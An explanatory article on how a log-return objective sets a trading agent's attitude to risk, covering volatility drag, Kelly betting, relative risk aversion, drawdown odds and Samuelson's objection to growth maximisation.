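# Log-return objectives, risky bets and risk-averse utility in trading agents

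## Returns, compounding and attitudes to risk

A trading agent is a program that repeatedly decides how much money to put into each available investment. Some agents follow a fixed rule, some learn by practising on past or simulated markets, and since about 2022 some have run on large language models, which take in news and prices and write out their decisions. Whoever sets up an agent must choose its objective, the quantity it should maximise. A common choice is the sum of the agent's log-returns, where a log-return is the natural logarithm of wealth after a period divided by wealth before it. Maximising this sum maximises the rate at which the agent's money compounds. The logarithm also builds in an attitude to risk that the owner of the money may not share.

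*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the newer agents as running a loop in which they take in market data, draw on a memory of earlier trades, reason about what to do, place orders and adjust to the result. In 80 of those studies, the system issued trades and faced their consequences in a replay of historical prices, a simulation or a live market.

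An agent that learns by trial and error receives a number, the reward, after each step, and over many rounds it shifts its behaviour towards whatever raises the expected total. The designer writes the formula for the reward. Each period's profit in dollars is the obvious formula but a poor one. The total reward is then total profit, and Ritter (2017), in *Machine Learning for Trading*, points out that this is the correct target only if risk is ignored. An agent that runs on a language model may receive no reward while it trades, in which case its objective is in its written instructions.

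### Simple returns and log-returns

If a holding rises from $100 to $110, its simple return r is the profit divided by the starting value, or 10%. Its log-return is ln(110/100), or 9.53%. In general, the log-return equals ln(1 + r). The two are nearly equal for small moves (a 1% gain is a log-return of 0.995%) but differ more for large ones. A 50% loss is a log-return of −69.3%, and a total loss is a log-return of minus infinity.

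Simple returns do not add up over time. A 15% gain followed by a 15% loss leaves 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.9775 of the original money, a net loss of 2.25%. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (Filos, 2018) gives this asymmetry as a reason practitioners prefer log-returns, since a log-return of +0.15 followed by one of −0.15 leads back exactly to the starting value.

Log-returns add because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If wealth runs through the values W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on up to W_T, then

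ln(W₁/W₀) + ln(W₂/W₁) + … + ln(W_T/W_(T−1)) = ln(W_T/W₀) = ln W_T − ln W₀.

When the growth ratios of successive periods are multiplied together, every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and cancels. This is convenient when rewards must be given one step at a time. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, wanted their stock-picking agent to do well on compound return and on the Sharpe ratio, which is expected return above cash divided by volatility (the standard deviation of returns). Neither is a sum of per-period amounts, but the logarithm turns compound return into one, so they used the log-return as one of their rewards.

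A drawback of this cancellation is that two agents that start with equal wealth and finish with equal wealth earn the same total log return, even if one of them lost half its money along the way.

Log-returns add over time but not across assets. An agent with half its wealth in a stock that doubles and half in cash earns a simple return of 50%, so its log-return is ln 1.5, or 40.5%. The weighted sum of the two log-returns is only 34.7%. To score a portfolio correctly, the designer has to sum the weighted simple returns, then take the logarithm of one plus that sum.

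### Volatility drag

Averages of simple returns overstate what an investor ends up with. *Diversification, Volatility, and Surprising Alpha* (2018) gives the example of an investment that gains 100% in one year and loses 50% in the next. The average return is 25% a year, but the investor is back where he started. The average log-return is zero, since ln 2 and ln 0.5 cancel. The average log-return per period is called the growth rate, and it is the rate at which wealth compounds.

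The size of the gap comes from the first two terms of the series for the logarithm, ln(1 + r) ≈ r − r²/2. Take the average of both sides. The average of r is the mean return μ. The average of r² is σ² + μ², where σ is the volatility, and over a short period μ² is so small beside σ² that it can go. What remains is

growth rate ≈ μ − σ²/2.

The term σ²/2 is the volatility drag. *The Variance Drain and Jensen's Inequality* (Becker, 2012) connects it to Jensen's inequality, which says that for any function whose graph bends downwards, such as the logarithm, the average of the function is never more than the function of the average. For log returns, the gap between the two is roughly half the variance. There are other approximations, and *Variance and the Inequality of Arithmetic and Geometric Means* (2014) recounts how Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, compared five on historical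 data.

With large swings the drag can exceed the average return. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, consider a player who repeatedly stakes all her wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average return is +5% a round. The standard deviation is 45%, so the drag is 0.45²/2, or about 10%, and the formula gives growth of about −5% a round. The exact figure is a loss of 5.1% a round, because one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds.

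A player can lose steadily at a game with a positive average return. After two rounds, $1 has become $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 or $0.36 with equal probability. The average is $1.10, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average has grown to about $131, while the median player holds half a cent and only about 14% of players are ahead. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) attributes the rising average to a few players whose enormous winnings outweigh the near-zero wealth of everyone else.

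The trouble comes from reinvesting everything. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) contrasts playing this gamble many times in sequence, where each result becomes the next stake, with playing it many times in parallel, where the payoffs add. Someone who bet a dollar on each of a thousand separate coins would make about $50 in total, give or take $14. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude from this contrast that investors should judge gambles by their growth over time and don't need a theory of preferences, though many economists disagree.

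Borrowing makes the drag worse faster than it raises the return. Let L be the exposure, the money held in a risky asset as a multiple of wealth, so that L = 2 means the agent has borrowed as much again as it owns. With free borrowing, Bongiorno, Manolakis and Mantegna (2026), in *Neural Network-Driven Volatility Drag Mitigation under Aggressive Leverage*, give the growth rate as

Lμ − L²σ²/2.

Doubling the exposure doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

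Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which aim to deliver a fixed multiple of an asset's return each day, put this in front of ordinary investors. If an asset falls 5% and then rises 5%, its holder is down 0.25%. A fund with twice the exposure falls 10%, rises 10% and is down 1%, four times as much. This two-day case comes from Murray and Sammon (2026), in *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs*, who also report how quickly the effect grows with the asset's volatility. In 2025 the stocks behind single-stock leveraged funds had a daily volatility of 3.71%, against 1.35% for the indices behind broad equity funds, which makes the drag about 7.6 times larger at the same exposure. At a daily volatility of 5%, they calculate, the stock must return 98.4% in a year merely for the double-exposure fund to keep level with it, and most of that hurdle is drag. (Their own drag formula has L(L − 1) where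 the one above has L². They compare the fund with L times the asset's log-return, and that yardstick already contains some of the drag.)

Leverage can raise returns despite drag. Murray and Sammon find that leveraged funds on broad indices earned investors over $40 billion more than the same money would have earned in the unleveraged indices, because markets rose and volatility was modest. Leverage helps when the return it adds exceeds the drag.

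### Utility and relative risk aversion

Economists can rank gambles by growth, but they also have a more general method, utility theory, which allows investors to differ in their attitudes to risk. *Understanding Risk-Aversion through Utility Theory* (Rao, 2020) introduces it with a coin flip that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. People first say the game is worth $50, then, after some thought, a little less.

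Expected utility theory accounts for the "little less" with a function u that converts wealth into satisfaction. The investor ranks gambles by the average of u(W), where W is wealth after the gamble. If u is concave, each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. A loss then reduces satisfaction more than an equal gain increases it, so the investor would rather have the average for certain than take the gamble. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Attitudes Towards Risk* show that the converse also holds, so an investor is averse to risk exactly when u is concave. The notes also define the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an investor values as much as a given gamble. Utility has no natural units, and the certainty equivalent expresses it in dollars.

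How concave is u? For gambles that scale with wealth, as investments do, the useful measure is relative risk aversion,

γ = −W u″(W) / u′(W),

the curvature of the utility function divided by its slope and multiplied by wealth. In the power family γ is the same at every level of wealth:

u(W) = W^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

An investor with γ = 0 cares only about average wealth. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm, u(W) = ln W, replaces it as the limiting case. The MIT notes show that an investor with constant γ puts the same fraction of wealth into a risky asset whether he has a thousand dollars or a billion.

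The gamble from the last section shows how much γ matters. An investor with $100 has an even chance of ending with $150 or $60.

| γ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | $105.00 |
| 0.5 | $99.93 |
| 1 | $94.87 |
| 2 | $85.71 |
| 4 | $74.05 |

The investor with γ = 0 would pay $5 to play, while the one with γ = 4 would give up a quarter of his wealth to avoid playing. The entry for γ = 1 is a loss of 5.1%, the same as the loss per round in the repeated game, because the certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility is the square root of 150 × 60, which equals the $100 starting wealth multiplied by the typical player's growth factor.

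An agent's log-returns over a whole trading career sum to ln W_T − ln W₀. No decision can change starting wealth, so maximising the expected sum is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is what an investor with γ = 1 does. Choosing the log-return as the objective therefore sets γ to 1.

For wealth that compounds smoothly, Rao's slides give a compact version of the certainty equivalent. With exposure L to an asset whose expected return above cash is m, and cash that pays nothing, an investor with relative risk aversion γ values the position as highly as a sure growth rate of

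Lm − γL²σ²/2.

At γ = 1, the deduction for risk equals the volatility drag. An investor with γ = 3 would deduct three times as much for the same position.

### A coin and an asset

Two examples are enough to work out most of what follows from a log-return objective. The first is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money, so a dollar bet on heads wins or loses a dollar. Its edge, the expected profit per dollar staked, is 20 cents. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, let 61 people bet on this coin, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals. Each started with $25, had half an hour to bet, and was promised the final balance, up to $250. Although the players were told the odds, 28% went bust and only 21% reached the maximum. A player who always staked between 10% and 20% of the account would have reached it about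 95% of the time. The players knew they had an edge, but most of them chose their stakes badly.

Staking 20% of wealth on heads every time is the Kelly bet for this coin, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Each flip multiplies wealth by 1.2 or 0.8, for an average gain of 4% and a growth rate of 2%. Over 300 flips without the cap, $25 grows to $3,220,637 on average. For someone with logarithmic utility and no other money, the certainty equivalent is $10,504, less than a third of 1% of that average. Haghani and Dewey think most people are more averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies, which would make their certainty equivalent lower still.

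The second example is an asset with an expected return of m = 6% a year above cash and a volatility of σ = 20%, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.3. Cash pays nothing. These figures are roughly similar to a stock market's. Haghani and Dewey put the return on US shares over the past fifty years at a bit over 5% after inflation, with a standard deviation of about 15%, for a ratio of about 0.33. An important difference from the coin is that an agent can borrow to hold more of the asset than it has money for.

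An agent with all its wealth in this asset (L = 1) grows at 6% − 2% = 4% a year. An agent that borrows to hold twice as much (L = 2) grows at 12% − 8% = 4% a year. A log-return objective therefore ranks the two positions equally, although the first has a volatility of 20% and the second 40%. For an investor with γ = 3, the first position is worth exactly as much as cash, and the second is as bad as losing 12% a year for certain. If that investor owns the money and the agent's only objective is the sum of log-returns, the agent is indifferent between the two positions and may take the one that is much worse for the investor.

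## Working out the bets that a log-return objective asks for

The example asset grows at 4% a year at an exposure of either 1 or 2, and its growth peaks somewhere between the two. A learning agent whose reward is its log-return moves towards the exposure at that peak, called the Kelly bet, as its training improves. A few lines of calculus give the size of this bet, first for the coin and then for the asset.

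### The Kelly bet on the coin

A player who stakes a fraction f of wealth on heads at every flip of the 60% coin multiplies wealth by 1 + f after a head and by 1 − f after a tail. Over a long run about six flips in ten are heads, so the growth rate per flip is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is

g′(f) = 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f) = (0.2 − f) / ((1 + f)(1 − f)).

For any stake below 100%, the denominator is positive, so growth rises until f reaches 0.2 and then falls. The Kelly bet is therefore 20% of wealth. The table shows what happens to $25 over 300 flips at five stakes.

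| Stake | Growth per flip | Median wealth after 300 flips | Average wealth after 300 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88% | $346 | $495 |
| 10% | 1.50% | $2,279 | $9,506 |
| 20% | 2.01% | $10,504 | $3.2 million |
| 30% | 1.47% | $2,087 | $977 million |
| 40% | −0.24% | $12 | $266 billion |

Average wealth keeps rising as the stake increases, but median wealth peaks at the Kelly stake, which maximizes expected log return. Betting half the Kelly stake gives about three quarters of the maximum growth rate, and betting twice the Kelly stake gives a slightly negative growth rate.

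Growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, states the theorem that at larger stakes, wealth shrinks towards nothing with probability one if the game goes on for ever, even though every flip has a positive expected profit. Thorp used the Kelly rule at the blackjack tables in the 1960s and later in running an investment partnership.

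For an even-money bet with win probability p and loss probability q, the same calculation gives a stake of p − q, which is the edge. If a winning dollar earns b dollars, the stake becomes (bp − q)/b, or edge divided by odds. With a 14% edge, the stake is 14% of wealth at even money but only 2.8% at odds of 5 to 1, where most bets lose.

The horizon doesn't appear in any of these formulas. Thorp shows that if the coin's bias changed from flip to flip, the player should still stake each flip's own edge, because total log-return is a sum and the player can maximise each term separately. A log-return agent doesn't need to plan for later bets unless today's bet affects what it can do tomorrow, as it does when trading is costly.

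### The Kelly bet on the asset

For an asset with expected return m above cash and volatility σ, the growth rate at exposure L was Lm − L²σ²/2. Its slope is m − Lσ², which reaches zero at

L* = m/σ².

With m = 6% and σ = 20%, the log-optimal fraction of wealth to hold in the asset is m/σ² = 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. An agent with $100 therefore borrows $50 and holds $150 of the asset.

The volatility of this portfolio is L*σ = m/σ, which is the Sharpe ratio, S. Here it is 30% a year. Substituting L* into the growth formula gives maximum growth of S²/2, or 4.5% a year above cash. So the Sharpe ratio alone determines both the growth above cash and the volatility of a Kelly investor who can borrow freely at the cash rate. A low-volatility asset and a high-volatility one with the same Sharpe ratio give the same result, with different amounts of borrowing.

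An agent that holds c times the Kelly exposure has growth of (S²/2) × c(2 − c), so it keeps a proportion c(2 − c) of the maximum growth. This proportion is 0.75 at c = 0.5, almost the same as for the coin. It is 0.99 at c = 0.9 and zero at c = 2. The growth curve is symmetrical about its peak, so for every exposure above the Kelly bet there is a smaller one with the same growth and less volatility. The exposures of 2 and 1 in the example are one such pair.

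Higher borrowing costs quickly reduce the optimal exposure. Thorp takes rough historical figures for US shares (an 11% return, 15% volatility and 6% on Treasury bills) and gets an exposure of 2.22. If the investor has to borrow at 8% instead of 6%, the optimal exposure drops to 1.33. The example asset is even more sensitive, since a borrowing rate two points above the cash rate would remove any reason to borrow.

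The formula m/σ² assumes that returns are small at each step and roughly symmetrical. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, give a bet on which it fails. The bet gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05, for an average profit of 9.5%. Mean over variance is 1.65, so a player who cannot borrow would stake everything, and their money would shrink by 1.7% a bet. Averaging the logarithm over the two outcomes gives the true Kelly stake, 67%, and growth of 4.0% a bet. Selling insurance against a market crash has the same pattern of steady small gains and rare ruinous losses. An agent that bets the true Kelly stake in such a case will seem to be betting too little if its position is checked against m/σ².

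### What Kelly, Latané and Breiman proved

The rule came out of communication theory. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler whose private wire brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet at the original odds. If the wire is always right, he stakes everything and doubles his money every time. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still maximises his expected wealth, but he will go broke with probability one if he keeps betting indefinitely. Betting with a wire that is right 60% of the time is the same problem as betting on the coin. Kelly proved that the gambler's maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined it. For the 60% wire, that rate is 0.029 bits a game, equivalent to the 2.0% growth in the table.

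He then compared two gamblers who each always stake a fixed fraction of their money. With probability one, the gambler who uses the growth-maximising fraction will "eventually get ahead and stay ahead". This follows from the law of large numbers. Over many games, a gambler's average log-return approaches its expected value, so the gambler with the higher expected log-return eventually has more money.

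Kelly showed only that his strategy beats rivals who stake in a fixed way, and he left open whether varying the stakes could do better. He conceded that if play stopped after a set number of games, the right stake would depend on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich. He also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. That gambler should maximise expected profit and stake the whole dollar, because his winnings never compound. A trading agent whose owner withdraws its profits every evening is in the same situation, so the argument for log-returns no longer applies to it.

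Henry Latané asked in a dissertation (Latané, 1957) how a rational portfolio manager with given beliefs about probabilities should choose among portfolios. In *Criteria for Choice Among Risky Ventures*, Latané (1959) proposed choosing the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return, and so the highest growth rate. He justified this with an intuitive argument about long-run results. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, credit him with introducing the idea to finance independently of Kelly.

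Leo Breiman proved the general theorems in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961). They compare Kelly betting with any rival strategy, including one that raises or cuts stakes in response to past results. As a target sum grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly betting. Whatever the target, Kelly betting takes at most a fixed number of bets longer on average than the quickest alternative. Breiman also proved that the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's always converges to a finite limit, which is zero if the rival's bets keep differing by enough from the Kelly bettor's.

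For a fixed number of bets and a fixed target, other strategies can be better than Kelly betting. Thorp's extreme example is a player who has ten flips to multiply his money by 1,024, so he must stake everything every time. With the 60% coin he succeeds about 0.6% of the time, while a Kelly bettor has no chance.

Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, explain why Breiman compared fortunes when Kelly had compared growth rates. Suppose one gambler has $1 after n bets and another has e^√n dollars. Both have a long-run growth rate of zero, yet after 10,000 bets the second has e¹⁰⁰ dollars. They also proved that, after any number of bets, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is never above 1. This result doesn't separate Kelly from the many other strategies for which the ratio is exactly 1. Half Kelly on the coin is one of them, because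 0.6 × 1.1/1.2 + 0.4 × 0.9/0.8 = 1. The inverse ratio does separate them. The full-Kelly player's wealth divided by the half-Kelly player's averages 1.01 after one flip and 2.7 after a hundred, and Finkelstein and Whitley show that this average exceeds 1 against every essentially different strategy.

These results describe what Kelly betting achieves, but they don't show that an investor should want the fastest growth. The economist Paul Samuelson opposed the rule on this point for decades. Thorp (1971), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, accepts this limit. He offers the logarithm as a rule for investors whose goal is growth and does not claim that it describes people's preferences.

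### Why the objective keeps adding exposure

A log-return agent has $100 and can take a gamble with an even chance of ending with $200 or $50. The average outcome is $125, but the two log-returns, +69.3% and −69.3%, cancel, so the agent values the gamble at exactly $100 and is indifferent to taking it. It is risk-averse in money, because it values the gamble at $25 less than the average outcome, but risk-neutral in the logarithm of wealth. It is also indifferent to an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $10. An investor with a relative risk aversion of γ = 3 would value the first gamble at $69 and the second at $14.

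Because the agent is risk-neutral in log wealth, the spread of log-returns around their average has no effect on the total it maximises. Volatility matters to it only through the drag, so it adds exposure until the next unit adds no growth. In the asset example, extra exposure adds growth at a rate of 6 percentage points per unit at first, 3 at an exposure of 0.75, and zero at 1.5. Going from half Kelly to full Kelly raises the agent's growth from 3.4% to 4.5% a year and doubles its volatility from 15% to 30%, so the second 15 points of volatility add only the last quarter of the growth.

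The same logic can make the agent buy protection. Finkelstein and Whitley describe a fair coin with two bets on it. The first wins $100 per dollar on heads and loses the dollar on tails. The second loses $10 per dollar on heads and wins a dollar on tails, so its expected profit is negative. The growth-maximising player puts 54% of his wealth on the first bet and 46% on the second, which gives him half the expected profit of putting everything on the first. With the first bet alone, he would stake about half his wealth. Heads would multiply his money by 50.5 and tails would cut it almost in half. With both bets, heads still multiplies it by 50.5, but tails leaves him with 92%. He takes the hedge because it raises growth, and would reject one that smoothed his returns but lowered growth.

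Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives a different explanation for the agent's boldness: the logarithm leads to very large bets because its risk aversion is "essentially zero". He means absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, which is 1/W for the logarithm, or one in a million for someone with a million dollars. That number depends on the units (counting in cents makes it a hundred times smaller), and it is tiny for any rich investor with power utility. An investor with γ = 4 and the same wealth has an absolute risk aversion of four in a million, yet holds a quarter of the Kelly exposure. Relative risk aversion, which determines the share of wealth at stake, is 1 for the logarithm, and Ziemba and MacLean list both measures side by side. Breiman called the Kelly policy "conservative", which is true compared with staking everything.

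A log-return objective leads to large bets when the expected return is high relative to the variance. If a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a volatility of 10%, its expected return above cash is 20%, and the Kelly exposure is 0.20/0.01 = 20. The agent therefore borrows $19 for every dollar it owns and runs at a volatility of 200% a year. In theory, its typical wealth multiplies by 7.4 every year. But a 5% fall in the strategy would wipe it out if the fall happened too fast for the agent to reduce its position.

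Thorp describes a company portfolio that Art Quaife analysed in 1997, using 63 months of returns on shares in Berkshire Hathaway, shares in a small biotechnology firm, an S&P 500 index fund and Treasury bills. With unlimited borrowing, the growth-maximising portfolio held about $20 of shares for every dollar of the company's wealth, at a volatility of about 200%. Thorp says holding it would be foolish, because market prices jump, nobody can rebalance continuously, and the data came from the strongest bull market on record. In October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 23% in one day. An investor with an exposure of 2 who didn't trade would have ended that day with an exposure of 2.85, because the debt stays the same while the assets shrink. An exposure of 6.2, which Thorp's formula gives for Berkshire Hathaway alone on cautious assumptions, would lose 143% of the investor's wealth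 in the same fall.

Many small edges can also add up to a large bet. If an agent found ten uncorrelated assets like the one in the example, the Kelly portfolio would hold 1.5 times wealth in each, for a total exposure of 15 times wealth and a volatility of 95%. The limiting case is a riskless arbitrage, in which two equivalent securities trade at different prices. Growth there rises without limit as the position grows, so the Kelly bet is as much as the agent can borrow.

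Most designers therefore cap the exposure. An agent capped at an exposure of 1 holds 1 whenever m/σ² exceeds 1. At an expected return of 6%, that includes every volatility up to 24.5%. If the market's volatility doubled from 12% to 24%, the agent would not sell anything, and someone watching its trades would think it ignored risk altogether.

A cap also changes what the agent buys. In Quaife's portfolio with free borrowing, the index fund, the least volatile of the three shareholdings, made up over 60% of the exposure. With exposure limited to 2, the portfolio held none of the fund, with 1.5 in Berkshire Hathaway and 0.5 in the biotechnology firm, whose shares had a volatility of 77% a year. With no borrowing, the split between the same two was 63% and 37%. When borrowing is limited, the agent can no longer borrow enough to get high growth from a low-volatility asset, so it buys more volatile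 ones.

### How much a Kelly bettor can lose

The spread of outcomes has no effect on the objective, so someone has to check it separately. A good first measure is the probability that the agent's wealth ever falls to a given fraction x of its starting value.

When wealth falls to a fraction x of its starting value, log wealth falls by d = −ln x. To fall by d₁ + d₂, log wealth must first fall by d₁ and then by a further d₂. With a fixed exposure, the chance of that further fall is the same as it would be for an agent starting fresh, so the two chances multiply. The chance of a fall of d must therefore have the form e^(−kd) = x^k for some number k.

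To find k, let a short time t pass and call the change in log wealth Δ. The distance to the barrier grows by Δ, so the chance of ever reaching it changes by a factor of e^(−kΔ). On average over everything that might happen in that time, the chance must stay where it was, so the average of e^(−kΔ) is 1. If g is the growth rate and v the variance of the agent's log-returns per year, this average is about 1 − kgt + k²vt/2. Setting it equal to 1 gives k = 2g/v. At a share c of the Kelly exposure, g is S²c(2 − c)/2 and v is c²S². The Sharpe ratio cancels, leaving Thorp's formula:

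chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth = x^(2/c − 1).

At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the agent has a one in two chance of ever losing half its starting wealth and a one in ten chance of ever losing 90% of it. At half Kelly the exponent is 3, and the chance of ever losing half falls to one in eight. These figures hold for any asset whose price moves without jumps, however good the asset is. A better asset makes wealth grow faster but also leads the agent to bet more, and the two effects cancel. The next table applies the formula to the example asset.

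| Exposure | Share of Kelly bet | Volatility | Growth above cash | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever losing 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1/2 | 15% | 3.4% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2/3 | 20% | 4.0% | 25% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 30% | 4.5% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 4/3 | 40% | 4.0% | 71% | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A log-return objective ranks exposures of 1 and 2 equally, but an exposure of 2 has almost three times the chance of halving the agent's wealth and 32 times the chance of losing 90% of it.

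The formula measures losses from the starting sum, but investors usually measure drawdown, the fall from an earlier peak. The odds of a given percentage fall are the same from every new peak, so an agent that trades forever at any fixed fraction of Kelly will eventually suffer a drawdown of any given depth, though deep ones are much rarer at half Kelly. Thorp also calculates the chance of doubling before halving as two in three at full Kelly and eight in nine at half Kelly. He reports that most gamblers and investors he has known strongly prefer to bet near half Kelly.

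Ziemba reports a simulation that he and Donald Hausch ran in the 1980s. A player starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, which is larger than most investors ever see. The bets range from a 57% chance of winning at even money, where the Kelly stake is 14% of wealth, to a 19% chance at 5 to 1, where it is 2.8%. Ziemba and Hausch simulated the game 1,000 times at full Kelly and at half Kelly.

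| Result of 1,000 runs | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Highest final wealth | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs that ended ahead | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| Runs that lost half or more | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 16.6% | 0.1% |

The median full-Kelly player multiplied his money by 17, but one in eight was behind after 700 favourable bets, and the unluckiest had lost 98%. Half Kelly cut the median final wealth by a little more than half, but its median log growth was 73% of full Kelly's, close to the theoretical three quarters. In a separate set of 2,000 runs, almost the same share of full-Kelly players finished ahead (88%), and the lowest final wealth was $4.

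Maximising log return can mean staking almost everything on near-certain bets. For a coin that wins 99% of the time at even money, the Kelly stake is 98% of wealth. Hsieh and Barmish calculate that over 252 such bets, one for each trading day in a year, the chance of a drawdown of at least 98% is 92%. A single loss is enough to cause one, and the chance of getting through 252 bets without a loss is 0.99²⁵², or 8%.

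The bet is correct under the agent's log-return objective. A loss leaves the agent with a fiftieth of its money, but six wins in a row more than make up for it. Half Kelly, a stake of 49%, keeps only 61% of maximum growth, so it gives up more here than it does with small edges. Anyone who doubts the 99% chance of winning, or who might need the money on the day of the loss, has reason to stake less. Ziemba and MacLean mention the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who judged that one company's shares had an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of becoming worthless. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%.

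### How long full Kelly takes to get ahead

Under Kelly's and Breiman's theorems, the full-Kelly bettor eventually ends up ahead of everyone else. How long this takes matters a good deal to an investor, because full Kelly has twice the volatility of half Kelly in the meantime.

In the asset example, full Kelly grows at 4.5% a year and half Kelly at 3.375%, so the expected lead in log wealth is 1.125 points a year. Both agents hold the same asset, one with twice the exposure of the other, and the gap between them has a volatility of 15% a year. After t years the expected lead is 0.01125t and its standard deviation is 0.15√t. For a 95% chance that full Kelly is in front, the lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so

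√t = 1.645 × 0.15 / 0.01125 ≈ 21.9, and t ≈ 480 years.

For an asset with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, full Kelly has a 57% chance of being ahead of half Kelly after five years and a 66% chance after thirty. For any asset with Sharpe ratio S, that chance reaches 95% after about 43/S² years, which is 43 years at a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 11 years at a Sharpe ratio of 2. On the 60% coin, it takes about 1,050 flips. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, full Kelly takes 120 years to have a 95% chance of being ahead of cash, while half Kelly takes only 53 because its smaller swings more than make up for its slower growth.

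In Thorp's example, a coin wins 51% of the time and the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. After 10,000 flips, a player staking 2% is ahead of players staking 1% or 3% by only half a standard deviation, so he has about a 69% chance of leading either one. This assumes that the players bet on the same flips, which means they share most of their luck. If they play separate games with the same odds, full Kelly takes five times as long to overtake half Kelly. For two agents trading different assets, each with a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, the wait would be 2,400 years. Track records of ordinary length are therefore almost useless for showing whether an agent bets too much or too little. Its volatility is a better guide, because it can be estimated fairly well from a few months of returns.

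*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, published in *Management Science*, concludes that log betting comes close to dominating within a moderate number of plays when risk is low. For risky ventures, such as holding speculative shares without diversifying, it can take quite a long time.

Thorp thinks the choice of stake matters even when the better strategy takes a long time to pull ahead. He compares two games with edges of 1.0% and 1.1%. A player betting one unit at a time needs two million plays before the better game has an 84% chance of having paid more, but nobody would choose the worse one. This comparison leaves out risk. The extra tenth of a percent adds none, whereas moving from half to full Kelly doubles the volatility from the first day and raises the chance of ever losing half the money from one in eight to one in two, in exchange for a lead that most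 investors would not live long enough to be confident of seeing.

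## Deciding how much risk the investor should want

A Kelly bettor's wealth compounds faster than anyone else's, but he has an even chance of losing half his starting money at some point. Whether an investor should accept that risk depends on what he wants the money for. Economists, mathematicians and gamblers have argued about this for more than fifty years. Choosing a log-return reward for a trading agent means choosing to maximize growth, so the agent's owner should first consider the arguments against doing so.

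### The case for growth

Thorp starts from the investor's goal. Some investors want to be almost certain of eventually having more money than someone who uses a substantially different strategy, and others want to reach a large sum in the shortest expected time. Breiman proved that maximising expected log wealth serves both goals. Thorp thinks that ending up ahead is the right goal for most institutional managers, and for rich families who spend only a small part of what they own. He recommends the logarithm for people with such a goal and says that investors with other goals will find it inappropriate.

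Thorp also reports that an institutional investor who followed the Kelly criterion beat every one of about 400 American mutual funds in 1970, but one good year isn't enough to show that the bets were the right size.

Harry Markowitz gave the strongest form of the long-run claim, in a passage that Ziemba quotes. If two portfolios, P and Q, are each rebalanced to fixed proportions and P has the higher expected log-return, then "with probability one, there comes a time such that forever after" the investor in P is richer than the investor in Q. Markowitz thought this was enough to say that P does better in the long run, but he added that it gives no particular investor with a finite life and bills to pay a reason to hold P. The time after which P stays ahead is also random, so nobody can know it in advance, and an investor whose P is ahead today can't tell whether Q will lead again.

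### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, first published in 1979, accepts the theorem that the log maximiser will almost surely beat him if they play for long enough. He denies that this gives him a reason to copy the log maximiser. He calls it a "false corollary" that a strategy almost certain to finish ahead must also have the higher expected utility. Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the Log-Normal Approximation to Optimal Portfolio Decision Making*, trace the error to the law of large numbers, which had led several writers to hope that the logarithm could stand in for any investor's own utility function.

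Thorp agrees that the corollary is false, and found only two places in print that seemed to support it, a footnote by Latané and a preface by Markowitz. The inference fails because the size of the losses matters as well as the chance of finishing behind. As the horizon lengthens, finishing behind becomes less likely but the losses when it happens get larger, and for an investor who hates large losses, the increase in size can outweigh the drop in probability.

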